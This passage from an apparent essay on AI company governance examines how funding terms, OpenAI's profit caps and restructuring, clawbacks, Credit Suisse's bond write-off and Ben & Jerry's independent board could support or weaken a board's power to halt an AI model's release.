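For an AI developer, the later payment might depend on releasing the next model by December. If the board withheld the model, the company would miss the milestone, and the investors could keep their money without breaching the contract. The directors would know how much funding was at stake before they voted on a halt. Foley & Lardner warn of disputes over who decides whether a company has met a milestone, and over what happens when the investors' own vetoes kept the company from meeting it. A delay for safety would add a dispute over whether a model counts as released if only 50 testers can use it.

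A company can instead use staged funding to support a halt by making the second payment due on a fixed date, or when an outside reviewer certifies a halt. A guaranteed payment of $300 million would extend the hypothetical developer's survival from about 80 days to about 140, enough to outlast the 90-day delay.

Investors might still refuse to pay. If they do, the NVCA's optional penalty converts their preferred stock into common stock, which removes their liquidation preference and other special rights. Suppose an investor has paid $500 million for a tenth of the company. If the company is later worth $20 billion, the stake is worth $2 billion either way, and the investor loses little except its vetoes. If someone buys the company for $1 billion, preferred stock returns the full $500 million but common stock only about $100 million. The penalty therefore hurts investors most when a halt has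 badly damaged the company's value, which is also when they will most want to keep their money. It does not deter an investor who expects the company to fail completely, since both kinds of stock would then be worthless.

The model charter contains a similar "pay-to-play" term that penalizes investors who sit out a later round. These two terms probably support a halt more than any other standard terms, though nobody wrote them for that purpose. But the company can waive the penalty, and a management that wants to launch may prefer to do so and cite the missing money as its reason. Requiring a guardian's consent to any waiver would stop management from doing this alone.

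### Control without votes

Weiss argues that control over money can outweigh every formal right. A startup uses up its cash between funding rounds, so its investors gain leverage as the next round approaches. An investor can then ask for a different strategy, including an earlier release of an unsafe product, even without a vote. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's business partners can pressure the company even though most of their shares carry no vote. Weiss adds that a celebrated founder who threatens to leave may have as much leverage as an investor.

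Uber shows that investor pressure can work even against a chief executive with strong formal rights. In June 2017, after months of scandal at the ride-hailing company, five large investors sent Travis Kalanick, its co-founder and chief executive, a letter demanding that he resign. Mike Isaac of the *New York Times* reported that they held about 40% of the votes, which was not enough to remove him. Kalanick resigned within a day but kept his seat on the board. The pressure had not settled formal control of the board, and Benchmark, one of the five investors, sued him that August over his right to fill three more seats.

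Uber's investors acted because they thought Kalanick's conduct was damaging the company. Investors might pressure a reckless AI executive in the same way if they believed an accident would ruin them, so informal control doesn't always favor speed. But they would act only on harm that threatened their shares.

### The conditions on OpenAI's funding

OpenAI is a better test of Weiss's argument, because its investors had almost no formal control. A nonprofit governed the business, and investors had signed agreements that put its mission ahead of their returns. In October 2024 the company raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Reuters, which Weiss quotes, reported that the money depended on OpenAI changing its corporate structure and removing the cap on investors' profits within two years. Some reports said that investors could ask for their money back if it failed to do so, while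 the *New York Times* reported that their investment would turn into debt. Either way, if the nonprofit's directors refused to restructure, the company could owe billions of dollars.

The next funding round increased the amount OpenAI could lose by refusing to restructure. In March 2025 the company announced that it would raise up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, in a round led by the Japanese group SoftBank. The investors would pay $10 billion at first and up to $30 billion later in the year. SoftBank disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by 31 December 2025. If OpenAI missed that deadline, about nine months away, it stood to lose $20 billion of new money and the right to keep the earlier $6.6 billion.

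In December 2024, OpenAI published a plan under which the nonprofit would give up control and receive shares in a new public benefit corporation. The open letter Not for Private Gain asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block it. The letter argued that the nonprofit's directors owed the public a duty that the two officials could enforce, and that the officials would lose this power over the company's AI development if the nonprofit gave up control. In May 2025, OpenAI revised the plan so that the nonprofit would keep control.

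The company completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, about two months before SoftBank's deadline. The restructuring gave investors ordinary shares and removed the profit caps. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the nonprofit kept a stake of about 26% and the sole power to appoint and remove the new corporation's directors. SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion that December.

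Weiss's argument explains much of this. The investors could not outvote the nonprofit, yet they had the kind of shares they wanted within 13 months of the first conditional round. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also wanted the change. News of his plan to end the nonprofit's control came out in September 2024, before the $6.6 billion round closed, according to Transformer. A chief executive who already favors a restructuring may welcome an investor's deadline because it helps persuade a reluctant board. The public record doesn't show how much of the pressure came from investors and how much from management.

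The nonprofit's continued control of OpenAI is harder to explain by money alone, which is an important limit on Weiss's claim. Two state officials who had invested nothing in OpenAI could have challenged the restructuring in court, and the company changed its plan. Their formal power mattered because they needed nothing from the investors. The directors of a company that is running out of cash are in a much weaker position, whatever its charter says. The nonprofit's control may also matter less than it appears to. Transformer points out that almost the same people sit on both boards, so the nonprofit's directors would mostly be overruling themselves.

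SoftBank's deadline applied to OpenAI's restructuring, which is a different decision from halting its work, and neither round's reported conditions required the company to release a particular model. But a product milestone would work the same way. If a future investor made half of a $40 billion round depend on a launch date, a board that wanted more time for testing would stand to lose $20 billion in funding, even if no investor had vetoed the delay.

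## Do capped returns reduce the pressure to keep going?

Investors press a board to launch because they expect to profit from it. A capped return limits that profit, so in principle it gives them less reason to fight a halt. OpenAI's caps, which lasted from 2019 to October 2025, are the best test of the idea.

### The 2019 design

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power they needed, so they created a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap negotiated in advance, with any excess going to the nonprofit. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds (OpenAI, 2019).

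Other terms supported the caps. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the for-profit arm, and only directors without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The agreements putting the mission ahead of investors' returns also bound employees. The paperwork opened with a warning in a large purple box. A later version said that the company might never make a profit and that investors would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation."

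Weiss says the caps were meant to share the wealth from very advanced AI with everyone and to make investors and staff less inclined to chase profits at the expense of safety. The second purpose is the one that matters for a halt. Some people doubted from the start that the caps would ever have any effect. TechCrunch pointed out that a $10 million investment would not reach the cap until it had returned $1 billion.

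### When a cap changes what an investor wants

The payout to a capped investor is the smaller of two amounts:

payout = min(*s* × *V*, *m* × *I*)

The cap binds when *s* × *V* is larger than *m* × *I*, where *s* is the investor's share of the company, *V* is the company's value, *m* is the cap multiple and *I* is the money invested.

Suppose an investor pays $100 million for 1% of a company, with returns capped at 20 times the investment. The investor can receive at most $2 billion, and reaches that cap only when the company is worth $200 billion. The board then considers halting a release, and the halt would reduce the company's value by a quarter.

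| Company's value without the halt | Value with the halt | Loss to an uncapped investor | Loss to the capped investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $75 billion | $250 million | $250 million |
| $240 billion | $180 billion | $600 million | $200 million |
| $400 billion | $300 billion | $1 billion | nothing |

At $100 billion, the capped investor has the same financial reason to oppose the halt as an uncapped one. At $240 billion, the capped investor loses less from the halt than an uncapped one would. At $400 billion, the capped investor receives $2 billion with or without the halt and has no financial reason to object, unless the halt delays the payment.

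The investor in this example bought in when the company was worth $10 billion, so the cap takes effect once the company has grown twentyfold. For any cap, the company's value has to grow by the cap's multiple before the cap takes effect, and by more if the company issues new shares along the way. An investor with a cap of 100 times will therefore resist a halt like any other shareholder until the company's value has grown at least a hundredfold since they invested.

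### How high OpenAI's caps were

OpenAI never published its later caps. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the round capped at 100 times, and Weiss cites a rumor that Microsoft's first $1 billion was capped at 20 times. Much better evidence emerged in May 2026, when a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, went to trial. Court documents gave the investors' "target redemption amounts," the most each could receive. The University of Michigan had invested $20 million with a target of $2 billion, or 100 times its investment, The Next Web reported. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion with a target of $92 billion, or roughly seven times.

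*Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that, under terms agreed in 2023, OpenAI had to make $275 billion to pay everyone's target. This included $6.08 billion for the nonprofit, which held a small capped stake as well as its right to everything above the caps. From 2025, the investors' targets would grow by 20% a year until OpenAI paid them.

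When OpenAI was valued at $157 billion in October 2024, the combined caps were not close to binding. A year later, it was valued at about $500 billion. If the 20% increase applied to the whole $275 billion, the targets had risen to $330 billion by then, and the caps had probably begun to bind. This comparison is rough because a valuation doesn't measure what investors would be paid, and investors who joined after 2023 also had claims.

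An investor who has reached a fixed cap wants the money soon, since $2 billion next year is worth less than $2 billion today. A cap that grows by 20% a year pays the investor well for waiting. But David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk, pointed out that the increases came out of money that would otherwise go to the nonprofit. Suppose the company is worth $500 billion, the caps total $330 billion, and a training halt lasts a year. Even if the company loses no value, the caps rise to $396 billion, and the nonprofit, whose board has the authority to halt, loses $66 billion.

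A contract could stop the caps from growing during a certified halt, though investors would then have more reason to oppose the halt. Growing caps also become less effective over time. If the company's value had grown by only 10% a year after October 2025, the value at which investors reach their caps would have overtaken it in about five years, and investors would again have wanted growth as much as uncapped shareholders do.

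### Investors who profit in other ways

Weiss argues that caps have little effect on investors who can profit in other ways. Large technology companies often invest in AI startups to get early access to technology or to sell them computing power. Deals that included corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI startups in 2023. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic aims. Individuals can also have outside interests. Weiss cites reports that OpenAI did business, or discussed doing business, with companies in which Sam Altman held a stake.

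Microsoft, for example, earned more than $30 billion from its relationship with OpenAI between 2023 and 2025 through server rentals, sales of its Copilot assistant and a share of OpenAI's revenue, according to reporting cited by GeekWire. If OpenAI had withdrawn a major model, Microsoft could have lost some of this income immediately, however low the cap on its returns was.

However, many holders have no such income. The University of Michigan's endowment doesn't rent servers to OpenAI, and most employees have no stake in its suppliers. A binding cap can change what these holders want even if it hardly affects Microsoft. $92 billion was a large sum even for Microsoft, so a limit on it presumably had some influence. Weiss's argument is a good reason not to rely on caps alone, because it shows that a company needs to restrain its partners' commercial income separately.

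### Do caps make investors oppose safety spending?

Weiss also argues that a cap can hurt safety by making investors too cautious about money. He imagines a startup worth $100 million with two equal owners, Romeo and Juliette, who can each veto safety decisions. Only Romeo's payout has a cap. The managers propose a safety feature that has a 50% chance of raising the company's value to $120 million, perhaps by preventing lawsuits, and a 50% chance of lowering it to $90 million because of its cost. On average, the feature would add $5 million.

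Juliette expects to gain $2.5 million and supports it. Romeo's view depends on his cap:

- With a cap of $500 million, he expects the same gain as Juliette and supports the feature.
- With a cap of $50 million, he receives $45 million if the feature fails and only $50 million if it succeeds. Without the feature he would have had $50 million for certain, so he expects to lose $2.5 million and opposes it.
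- With a cap of $5 million, he receives $5 million whatever happens. Even a slight concern for other people would lead him to support the feature.

The mathematics is right, and setting a cap close to what investors already expect to receive is a real danger. But the feature in this example is good for both the public and the company, so shareholders with uncapped returns would pay for it anyway. A board needs the power to halt mainly for cases where safety costs shareholders money. Weiss accepts that in such cases a binding cap brings an investor's interests somewhat closer to society's.

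Romeo's caution can also help the public. Suppose the proposal were a rushed launch instead of the safety feature, and that it endangered the public but had the same effects on the company's value, a 50% chance of $120 million and a 50% chance of $90 million. Juliette would want to launch, but Romeo, with his $50 million cap, would veto it for the same reason he vetoed the safety feature. A cap near the expected payout makes an investor dislike every gamble, and an AI company's largest gambles are probably launches and training runs rather than safety features. This is the reverse of the problem in the *Trados* case, where common stockholders had much to gain from a risk and little to lose.

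### What the nonprofit gives up by stopping

Caps also affect how much the nonprofit loses from a halt. While the company is worth less than the total of the caps, the nonprofit loses very little, because almost all the money would have gone to investors and employees. The nonprofit's target was about 2.2% of the $275 billion. If OpenAI had shared payouts in proportion to the targets, a halt that cut the company's value from $200 billion to $150 billion would have cost the nonprofit about $1.1 billion.

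The nonprofit bears the whole loss from a halt as long as the company's value stays above the caps. If a halt reduces that value from $600 billion to $500 billion and the targets still total $275 billion, investors lose nothing and the nonprofit loses $100 billion. Directors who want to spend that money on curing diseases might well hesitate to halt. But they can't keep any of it, and investors who might otherwise have threatened them have little reason to. The strongest case for caps seems to be that they move the cost of a halt from people who would fight it for their own benefit to a charity that has a duty to put its mission first.

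Ordinary shares have since replaced the caps. With a 26% stake, the nonprofit loses $13 billion in the example where it used to lose $1.1 billion, and $26 billion in the one where it used to lose $100 billion. It now loses more from a halt when the company's value is below the old caps, and less when the value is far above them. But investors now share the loss whatever the company is worth, so they always have a financial reason to object.

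### How the caps ended

When OpenAI confirmed in May 2025 that it would remove the caps, investors had already made their new funding conditional on a restructuring. Altman said that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies." OpenAI told California's attorney general in a letter, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), that many potential investors had declined to invest because it could not offer them conventional, easy-to-understand shares.

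Luigi Zingales, an economist quoted in the newsletter Obsolete, thought a cap of 100 times the investment hardly limited OpenAI's ability to raise money. That is plausible for the first investors but not for later ones, since Microsoft's cap was closer to seven times. Obsolete argues more persuasively that investors would have had little reason to fight over the caps unless they saw a real chance of reaching them. The trial documents support this. OpenAI's value passed the 2023 total in the year after investors first asked to remove the caps.

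The October 2025 restructuring gave all shareholders the same type of stock. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, also received a warrant entitling it to additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

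In return, the nonprofit gave up its right to everything above the caps. Critics say this could cost it trillions of dollars, but the amount depends heavily on how fast OpenAI grows. Suppose the company reaches a value of $5 trillion without having paid anything out. After three annual increases of 20%, the 2023 targets would total about $475 billion, which would have left the nonprofit with around $4.5 trillion. After 15 increases, they would total about $4.2 trillion, which would have left it with $0.8 trillion. A 26% stake would be worth $1.3 trillion in both cases, before counting the warrant or any dilution. The nonprofit therefore gave up the most if OpenAI grows very fast, which is also when a halt would be most likely to matter.

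Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warns that the warrant could lead the Foundation to favor speed over caution. The warrant probably has little effect on the decision to make a short halt. OpenAI will measure the share price at the end of the 15 years, so a 90-day delay to one model would barely change the result, though a training halt of several years might change it more.

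### Why the caps did not last

Altman told Congress in 2023 that "binding legal commitments" capped the profits of investors and employees, according to the open letter Not for Private Gain. The commitments were binding, but they could still be renegotiated. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI had promised lasting commitment to its mission while reserving the freedom to update its structure. The 2023 terms let the caps grow, and the company removed them in 2025.

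OpenAI's restructuring removed the caps on investors' and employees' returns. Microsoft, which could have blocked it, agreed in exchange for its stake and changes to its partnership with OpenAI. The nonprofit's board, which could also have refused, approved the terms unanimously. The public, which stood to benefit most from the money above the caps, had no vote.

Musk's lawsuit did not restore the old structure either. In May 2026, a jury found that he had sued too late (Fortune, 2026), so it did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its commitments to the nonprofit.

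A cap is especially vulnerable to this kind of renegotiation. Investors accept it easily while the company is small because it costs them almost nothing. By the time the company has grown enough for the cap to make them indifferent to a halt, the cap is costing them a great deal of money, which gives them a strong reason to seek its removal. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who didn't need the investors' money, could have fought to keep the caps in 2025, but they used their leverage to obtain safety powers for the nonprofit and allowed the caps to be removed.

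## Can clawbacks and cancelled equity enforce a halt?

A cap limits how much investors and staff can gain from a launch, but other terms take away money or shares they already have. A clawback recovers pay or shares the company has already handed over, and a cancellation right lets the company cancel someone's equity or buy it back cheaply. A board could use such terms to punish an executive who releases a model during a halt, or to cancel part of what the company owes its investors when a halt begins. But a company can also use them to keep former employees quiet, which weakens a board's power to halt because directors depend on staff to tell them that a model is dangerous.

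### What an executive could lose

Suppose a board halts a release and the head of product puts the model on sale anyway. She holds shares worth $40 million, including $12 million unvested, and she received a $2 million bonus last year.

The unvested shares are the easiest to take, because under most equity plans they never vest if the company dismisses her. To take the other $28 million, the company needs a contractual right to repurchase vested shares, usually for the price she paid. It can then send her a notice and a small payment, and she has to sue if she objects. The bonus is the hardest to recover, because she may have spent it and the company would have to take her to court.

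The larger the penalty, the lower the chance of punishment needed to deter her. If the launch raises the share price by 25%, her stake grows from $40 million to $50 million. If the company can cancel only her unvested shares, which would by then be worth $15 million, she still gains on average from launching when the chance of punishment is below two-thirds. If it can cancel all her shares, a chance of just over 20% is enough to deter her.

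Even 20% may be optimistic, because the directors would decide whether to punish her after the launch had made everyone's shares, including their own, 25% more valuable. An executive who owns few shares or is already very rich also has little to fear. The threat probably works better on the people who carry out a release than on the person who orders it. An engineer with $3 million of stock at risk has good reason to ask for the board's written approval before switching the model on.

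### What Delaware courts will enforce

Two recent rulings make it easier for companies to take equity from staff. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie*, a financial firm withheld money from former partners who went on to compete with it. The Court of Chancery found the firm's terms unreasonable. As Quinn Emanuel explains, the court thought protecting competition mattered more than enforcing the contract.

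Delaware's Supreme Court reversed that decision in January 2024. It applied the "employee choice" doctrine, under which a departing partner chooses between competing and keeping the money. Judges enforce a forfeiture term like any other contract term, without asking whether it is reasonable, except in cases such as bad faith or extreme unfairness. Epstein Becker Green's *Free to Forfeit* quotes the court's view that people have a right to make "good and bad contracts" and that the law enforces both.

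*Ainslie* concerned a limited partnership, where Delaware gives the parties unusual freedom. The second case, *LKQ Corp. v. Rutledge*, involved an ordinary corporation that recycles car parts. LKQ gave about 2% of its workforce restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares later. Recipients agreed to give up the units if they left and competed with LKQ. According to Ogletree Deakins, LKQ tried to enforce this agreement against Rutledge, who had been a plant manager there for more than a decade.

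In December, the Delaware Supreme Court (2024) told a federal appeals court that *Ainslie* applied outside partnerships. It also saw no difference between withholding a benefit and demanding the return of one already paid, according to Debevoise (2024). The appeals court then sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether Rutledge had broken the agreement, without considering whether the agreement was reasonable.

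The reasoning in both cases seems to carry over fairly well to a halt, although neither was about someone who disobeyed an order at work. An executive who knowingly bypasses a halt has a choice, because she could keep her shares by waiting. A safety clause also doesn't discourage anyone from joining a rival, which was the Court of Chancery's concern. An engineer who releases a model without knowing about the halt has no such choice, and a judge might be more sympathetic to him. Many AI researchers work in California, whose courts generally protect employees more than Delaware's do and might not apply Delaware law at all.

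The rulings could also help a company keep its researchers during a training halt of, say, six months, because a term like LKQ's makes it expensive to leave for a competitor. However, California refuses to enforce most agreements not to compete, so such a term would be least reliable there, where AI companies need it most. A company can also use the same term against people who leave because it refused to halt.

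### Why the SEC's clawback rule doesn't reach safety

Rule 10D-1 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already requires companies listed on American exchanges to have a clawback policy. If a company has to correct its published accounts, it must recover any incentive pay that executives received because of the error. Vinson & Elkins' *SEC Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Clawback of Executive Compensation* explains that the rule covers current and former executives and reaches back three years. JD Supra's *What You Need to Know About the SEC's Final Clawback Rules* adds that it applies even to executives who did nothing wrong.

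Suppose an executive earns a $5 million bonus for reaching a revenue target, and corrected accounts show that she should have received only $3 million. Under Rule 10D-1, the company must recover $2 million. Now suppose she reached the target by releasing a model that the board had halted. The customers did pay, so the accounts are correct and the rule lets her keep the whole $5 million.

A listed AI company could write a broader clawback policy of its own, but that policy would lack the most useful feature of the SEC's rule, which is that the company has very little freedom to waive repayment. A board that adopts a safety clawback voluntarily can usually repeal it or excuse a particular executive.

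### Skype's worthless options

Yee Lee joined Skype, the internet calling company, in March 2010. A group of investors led by the private equity firm Silver Lake had recently bought it from eBay. He left after about a year, while Microsoft was preparing to buy the company for $8.5 billion, and found that he would make nothing from his vested stock options.

A stock option is a right to buy a share at a price fixed when the company grants the option. If that price is $10 and the share is later worth $30, the holder can normally make $20. But *Skype's latest stock option mess* (om.co) reported that Skype had a right to buy the shares back at the grant price, so it could pay $10 for the $30 share and leave the employee with no profit. Lee (2011) published a letter in which one of Skype's lawyers told him his options had "no financial value."

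Options at Skype took five years to vest, a year longer than usual. *Skype options fake vesting* (Schireson, 2011) explained that even after vesting, employees who left kept their options only if Skype had dismissed them without cause. The option agreement referred readers to a separate partnership agreement for the details, and Fortune's *Skype* (2011) called that passage "intentionally incomprehensible." The terms applied to American employees who had joined after the takeover, while many former eBay staff had ordinary options.

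Lee had signed the agreement and made no legal claim. In *Skype's stock situation*, Primack (2011) saw the dispute as a clash between private equity firms and the rest of Silicon Valley. Startup employees expected to own their vested options, but Skype's owners were used to different practices.

The buy-back right was meant to make people stay until the company was sold. AVC's *You Got To Be In It To Win It*, a post on a venture investor's blog, says that once employees understood such terms, they stopped believing their equity would ever pay and left for companies that offered a better deal.

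A safety clause could seriously hurt hiring, even though its purpose is very different from that of Skype's clause. A recruit who knows what happened at Skype may assume that a company with any right to take back vested shares will eventually use it against anyone it dislikes. The company would then have to offer more pay or lose some recruits to rivals whose shares carry no such condition. A clause that applies only to knowingly bypassing a written halt order should worry honest employees much less than one that applies to resigning, but only if they can find and understand it before accepting the job.

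### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticize it for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars (Piper, quoted in Willison 2024).

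Sam Altman replied the next day in a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so over an unsigned agreement, and he wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop." He also said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it.

Vox then obtained documents that complicated this account. One termination letter gave employees 60 days to sign a release of claims if they wanted to keep their vested units, OpenAI's form of equity at the time. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the letter, as the blog mhlakhani (2024) recounts from Vox's report. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed a nondisclosure agreement that offered the departing employee only equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms,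 and Nordot carried the news that it was changing its exit contract.

If OpenAI really never cancelled anyone's equity, then the threat alone was enough to deter criticism. That threat could have seriously undermined a halt. Suppose a safety researcher resigns because she thinks the chief executive is misleading the board about a model. The directors would badly need to hear from her, since most of their other information comes from management. She would risk losing several million dollars in equity if she told a journalist, and she might reasonably wonder whether speaking to a director also counted as criticism.

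Public anger made OpenAI drop these terms within days, which no court had done. Potential hires could read the reports, and staff had already shown in November 2023 how much pressure they could put on the company. Concern for reputation therefore restrains the abuse of clawbacks fairly well, but it may also deter their legitimate use. If a board cancelled the shares of a popular research chief who had bypassed a halt, many employees might take his side, and the directors would have to weigh the penalty against the risk of mass resignations.

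The episode also makes a safety clawback harder for OpenAI in particular. Altman was talking about separation agreements, but employees could quote his "full stop" if the company later claimed a right to take vested shares for any reason. Attaching the penalty to new, unvested grants would be safer, though the example of the head of product suggests how much weaker that penalty would be.

### Bonds that disappear

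A company can sell a bond whose contract cancels the debt if a particular event happens, so it doesn't have to recover anything from the investor. Banks have sold such bonds for more than a decade, and their experience is the closest existing test of what might happen if an AI company sold them.

Regulators require banks to raise part of their funding in forms that can absorb losses, such as Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds. If the bank gets into serious trouble, some AT1 bonds turn into shares and others become worthless. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 billion francs, ordinary debts of 92 billion and AT1 bonds of 3 billion, so its shareholders' equity is 5 billion. Bad loans then cost it 4 billion, which leaves only 1 billion of equity. Writing off the bonds reduces what the bank owes by 3 billion, which brings equity back to 4 billion even though the bank has received no new money.

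In March 2023, customers were losing confidence in Credit Suisse, and on the 19th the Swiss authorities announced that UBS would take it over. That evening FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its AT1 bonds, which had a face value of about 16.5 billion Swiss francs. Credit Suisse's shareholders received about 3 billion francs in the takeover, although shareholders normally lose everything before lenders lose anything.

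The bonds' contract caused much of the trouble that followed. Swiss rules allowed FINMA, in broad terms, to order a write-off to avoid insolvency. According to finews.asia's *What the AT1 Ruling Reveals About the Credit Suisse Rescue*, the contract also required that the usual ways of strengthening the bank's capital first be inadequate or unfeasible. FINMA had approved this narrower wording years before.

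Credit Suisse opposed the write-off. At 4:24 that Sunday afternoon, it told FINMA that it was short of cash but not of capital, and that cancelling the bonds would be "a gift of approximately 16 billion francs" to the buyer's shareholders. At about eight o'clock, the government authorized the write-off by adding an article to an emergency ordinance. FINMA issued its order two hours later. UBS benefited from the write-off and took Credit Suisse's place in the lawsuits, where it defended FINMA's order.

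### The litigation since 2023

About 3,000 bondholders appealed the write-off in some 360 cases. In October 2025 Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court ruled in one of them that it was unlawful. The court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025) explains that Credit Suisse had met its capital requirements, so the event described in the contract had not occurred. The state had helped the bank with cash, which did not count as strengthening its capital. The court also found that no statute clearly allowed the write-off and that the government's last-minute article was unconstitutional.

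The bondholders have not got their money back. The court did not decide whether to reverse the write-off, and it suspended the other cases. FINMA (2025) said it would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court. An investor quoted in Insurance Journal's *Credit Suisse Bondholders Given Fresh Hope by Swiss Court Ruling* (2025) asked who would pay the bondholders if they won.

Two rulings in 2026 went against the AT1 holders. In March the Supreme Court refused to let three investors see confidential exchanges between FINMA and UBS (Bloomberg Law, *Credit Suisse AT1 Holders Lose Bid to See Confidential Files*, 2026). In July an appeals court in New York rejected a separate suit against Switzerland (Frank, *CS-Übernahme*, 2026). The main case was still pending on 22 October 2026, more than three and a half years after the write-off (Bilanz, *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni*, 2026).

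The authorities have had more success cancelling bankers' bonuses. In May 2023 the finance ministry cancelled all or part of the bonuses owed to Credit Suisse's top three levels of management. The Federal Administrative Court held that the ministry could only suspend them while the rescue measures lasted, but the Supreme Court overturned that decision in October 2026. La Télé's *Le TF confirme la suppression des bonus chez Credit Suisse comme légale* (2026) reports that the judges found article 10a of the Banking Act a sufficient basis for the cancellation, and that the bank's later repayment of the state's emergency loans made no difference to them.

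The rulings so far fit a pattern in which a cancellation survives if the rule existed before the crisis and fails if the rule was written the same evening. That pattern may not hold, because the Supreme Court may still uphold the bond write-off too. Bilanz notes that the Supreme Court criticized the lower court for reading the law on bonuses too narrowly, and it could make the same criticism of the bond ruling.

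Switzerland has tried to settle some of these questions for the future. JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025) reports that new rules published in October 2025 define FINMA's powers more clearly and rank AT1 bondholders ahead of shareholders. An AI developer and its investors would have to settle such questions in their contract, because no regulator like FINMA has powers over a halted company.

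### Would a disappearing bond help a halted AI company?

A write-off reduces what a company owes, but Credit Suisse's emergency was a shortage of cash, and a halted AI developer would probably have the same problem. The hypothetical developer loses $150 million a month without its launch and runs out of money around day 80. If part of that loss is 9% interest on a $1 billion bond due in ten years, cancelling the bond saves $7.5 million a month, which makes the company's cash last about four more days.

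Insurers have a better arrangement, the catastrophe bond. Investors put their money into a separate account at the start. If a specified disaster happens, the insurer receives the money. Otherwise, the investors get it back with interest. An AI developer could issue a similar $300 million bond, with a certified safety halt as the specified event. The money would fund the developer through a 90-day delay, just as a guaranteed payment of the same size from its shareholders would.

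The bond would also give shareholders less reason to fight a halt. If the halt costs them $600 million in sales and the bond pays them $300 million, their loss is halved. But with a $1 billion bond, they would gain $400 million from the same halt, and the company might invent a safety problem to collect the money. The bond should therefore pay out less than the halt costs, and nobody who gains from the payment should decide whether the halt is genuine.

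Investors will want a higher return to cover the risk of a halt. Suppose they would accept 8% a year on a safe version of the bond and think there is a 5% chance each year of a halt that costs them everything. They would then need about 13.7%, or $41 million a year on $300 million, though interest earned by the account would cover part of this. The more likely investors think the board is to halt, the higher the rate they will want, so a company that is serious about halting has to pay more.

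### Writing a safety clause

The trigger should be an event that an outsider can verify. For staff, it might be knowingly training, releasing or continuing to offer a model covered by a written halt order. For investors, it might be a halt of at least 30 days after the model fails a named test. Credit Suisse's experience suggests using the same words in the bond, the charter and the safety policy, since investors will look for gaps between them. The staff clause should also state that resigning, criticizing the company or warning a director or regulator can never trigger it, because without that protection it could turn into the clause OpenAI had to abandon.

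Someone with no stake in the company should decide whether the trigger has been met, perhaps a mission guardian advised by outside evaluators. Both investors and an accused executive need a quick appeal to an independent arbitrator, with the executive's shares frozen in the meantime. Neither appeal should suspend the halt itself, because a dispute over money can last for years and a company can release a model in minutes.

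A clause like this makes it more expensive to ignore a halt order that the board or a guardian already has the right to give, but it gives nobody the authority to halt. It also isn't very durable on its own, because the company can forgive the executive, and bondholders would happily agree to delete a term that can only cost them money. The contract should therefore require the guardian's consent to any waiver or amendment.

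Enforcement would be stronger if a trustee held the executives' shares and the bond money from the start. The trustee could then act on the guardian's finding without asking a board that had just profited from the launch. The bond adds to the company's endurance by supplying cash. The staff penalty may reduce endurance slightly by making recruitment harder, so it would be worthwhile only if it applied to very few people in very clear cases.

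It is unclear whether any AI developer has a safety-triggered clawback or equity-cancellation clause. Companies rarely publish the agreements under which their staff hold shares, and OpenAI's exit terms became public only after Vox obtained the documents. Those terms threatened to cancel equity, but they protected the company from criticism and had nothing to do with a halt.

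## What happened at other companies where a mission body could overrule investors?

Many of the terms considered so far need a mission guardian to certify a halt, refuse a waiver or block an amendment. Very few companies with outside investors have had such a body. The longest-lasting example was at Ben & Jerry's, whose owner shared power for 25 years with directors it could not replace.

### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

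Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and made progressive causes part of the business. In April 2000 they agreed to sell it to Unilever, a consumer goods group. According to The Seattle Times' *$326 million persuades Ben & Jerry's to sell out* (2000), neither founder favored the sale, but shareholders pressed them to take an offer almost 25% above the market price. The founders obtained unusual terms, including an independent 11-member board (CNN, 2000).

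Cohen later filed the merger agreement in court as an exhibit to *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (Cohen, 2022). Unilever filled two of the 11 board seats, one of them with the chief executive. The other nine directors chose their own successors. Unilever owned all the shares, but it had to elect the nine directors' nominees and could remove one of the nine only at their request. The agreement divided the main decisions as follows.

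| Decision | Who had the final say |
|---|---|
| Hiring and firing the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting directors |
| The annual business plan | Unilever, if talks with the board failed |
| Finance, operations and anything not listed | Unilever |
| The social mission | The board, which had "primary responsibility" |
| New products, product standards, marketing and licenses of the brand name | The board could block the chief executive to protect the brand's integrity |

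The last of these powers resembles a right to halt a release. However, the chief executive, whom Unilever could fire, had to carry out the board's decision.

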